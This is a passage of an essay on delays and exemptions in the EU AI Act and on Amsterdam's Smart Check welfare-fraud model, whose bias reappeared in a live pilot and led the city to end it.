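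The EU had practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were many of the authorities that would check it. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that only a limited number of countries, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the European Commission of their contact points. Without standards or a regulator, the duty would have imposed costs on conscientious companies without affecting the others.

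Eguiluz, Laukyte and their co-authors use an old argument from technology policy against delay in regulating AI. When a technology is new, its harms are hard to foresee, and once they are obvious, changing it is expensive. They point to aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million as rules grew stricter. Better engines and navigation must explain some of that improvement, so the comparison can't show how much regulation achieved. But the concern about timing applies directly to the Omnibus because of how it treats systems already on sale.

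The AI Act's main protections against discrimination, its duties for high-risk systems, have had no measurable effect so far because they haven't started. Under Article 111, they will cover a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A developer that first sells a hiring model in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without examining its data for bias. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption also gives developers a reason not to repair a biased system, since a significant redesign would make all the duties apply to it.

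### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried many of these safeguards before any law required them. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In 2020 a court had stopped a national system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because it was too opaque, and in January 2021 the government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* gained access to Amsterdam's model and documents and published the story in June 2025.

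The city's model, Smart Check, assessed welfare applications and flagged those that officials should investigate for errors or fraud. It was an "explainable boosting machine" rather than a deep network. This kind of model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 features, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, age and nationality. Its builders hoped it would reduce needless investigations and be fairer than caseworkers' intuition.

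The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits and their advocates. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead.

Tests showed that the first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though it had no information about nationality. The builders reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted, and the disparity largely disappeared in their tests. In 2023 they tried the model on real applications for about three months. It was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November.

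A likely explanation is that the new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, much as patients elsewhere differed from those in Boston when researchers tested repaired X-ray networks. Chance may also have contributed, since a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group. Under Article 27, a city would have to complete its assessment before first using such a system. At that stage, the city could honestly have reported, based on the test before the launch, that Smart Check's builders had found and corrected the bias. It discovered the problem only in the live trial, and needed to know applicants' sex and nationality to do so.

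The city's officials concluded that the model was not good enough to use in the welfare office and went back to relying on caseworkers. This was a success for testing, because they had said they would stop if the pilot failed, and they did. It is still unclear whether the caseworkers are fairer, since ending the pilot removed the model's bias but not any bias that existed before it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city had consulted, objected to trying out a system with such basic problems on real people. Members of the Participation Council objected to the bias, but also to a policy that treated people asking for help as potential cheats. Even a model with perfectly equal error rates would have done that. The consultation made this objection public two years before the journalists published their account, but the council had no power to act on it, and the pilot ended because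 of its results.
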